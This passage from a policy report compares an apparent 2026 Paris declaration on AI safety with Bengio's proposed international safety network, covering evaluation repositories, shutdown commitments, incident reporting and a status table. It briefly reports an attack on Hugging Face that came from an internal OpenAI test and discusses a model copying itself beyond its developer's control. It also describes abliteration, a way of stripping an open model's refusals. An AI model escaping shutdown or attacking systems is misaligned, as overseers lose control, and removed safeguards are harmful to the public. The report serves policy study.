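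They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. It could contain test tools, risk assessments and instructions for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the format required every entry to record how many attempts an agent received, readers would see why one institute in the joint exercises reported 20% and another 89%.

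The declaration does not name an organisation to run the repository or set a date for opening it. The word "non-sensitive" also excludes some of the results defenders most need, so a network would need a confidential channel alongside the public repository.

Developers accepted more specific duties, promising to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to support independent evaluations where appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because the July attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, not from a product on sale. A shutdown mechanism would be much less useful once a model had copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

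In the declaration, the developers acknowledge a related risk from openly released models. Somebody can alter a model's internal workings to stop it from refusing harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. The developers do not promise to withhold models that people could alter in this way. Such a promise would not be simple to make, because independent researchers and a network's smaller laboratories need open models for their own work.

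The declaration's wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning systems in general, but they only recognise the value of improving current reporting arrangements and exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, so the declaration would give each a reason to contact the other if a similar attack happened, but it sets no deadline for exchanging records.

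### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration omits most of Bengio's network. It does not create a laboratory, a joint research programme, or a pool of money or compute. It does not commit governments to developing defensive AI or keeping a backup in another country. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement did not include a timetable or penalties.

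CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, says the Paris declaration is too weak to be effective, Stanciuc reports. She also points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. In 2025, CeSIA helped organise a campaign asking governments to agree on such limits, called "red lines", by the end of 2026. The declaration instead lets each signatory decide how much danger to accept. If two companies found that their models helped with a weapon in 5% of tests, one could delay its release and the other could continue, without either clearly breaking the declaration.

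CeSIA's criticism seems fair, because governments neither set a date for agreeing on the first limits nor required an automatic pause when an independent tester finds certain abilities. Defenders of the declaration could argue that common tests have to come before common limits. The NAAIMES exercises support this, since a limit means little if two institutes test the same model and get very different results. Some companies also might not have signed if Macron had asked for limits immediately. But these are good reasons to start with evaluation only if governments intend to set limits later.

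Governments also disagree about how closely to coordinate. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Burnham offered the British institute's expertise and planned to make AI a main focus of the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. Those positions are compatible with more joint testing. An umbrella organisation that could slow down a national laboratory would require a much larger commitment from both governments.

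### Which parts of the network exist

The table compares these arrangements, as of November 2026, with Bengio's proposal. "Partial" means some governments have funded, tried or formally promised a version of that part of the proposal.

| Part of the proposal | Status | Nearest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation among several countries | Exists | NAAIMES | Authority over its members |
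| Independent non-profit laboratories | Partial | LawZero | Laboratories in other countries |
| Shared mission | Partial | Paris Declaration | A binding charter and a ban on seeking dominance |
| Umbrella organisation | Missing | NAAIMES coordinates tests | Power to set rules, inspect laboratories and stop projects |
| Pooled money | Partial | LawZero's grant and the Alignment Project | A long-term fund that several governments control |
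| Pooled compute | Missing | Europe's planned gigafactories | Capacity reserved for the network |
| Joint research | Partial | NAAIMES exercises and the Alignment Project | Shared work on confidential systems |
| Defensive work | Partial | LawZero's planned guardrails | Joint programmes to protect software and detect pathogens |
| Incident warnings | Partial | Promises in the Paris Declaration | Deadlines and a confidential channel for all members |
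| Confidential sharing of defences | Missing | Bilateral tests by the US and UK institutes | Common security rules and secure sites |
| Backup if a host turns hostile | Missing | LawZero's planned office in Berlin | Models, chips and trained staff in a second country |
| Link to a body for all countries | Missing | Discussions at the United Nations | A global body with authority to set safety standards |
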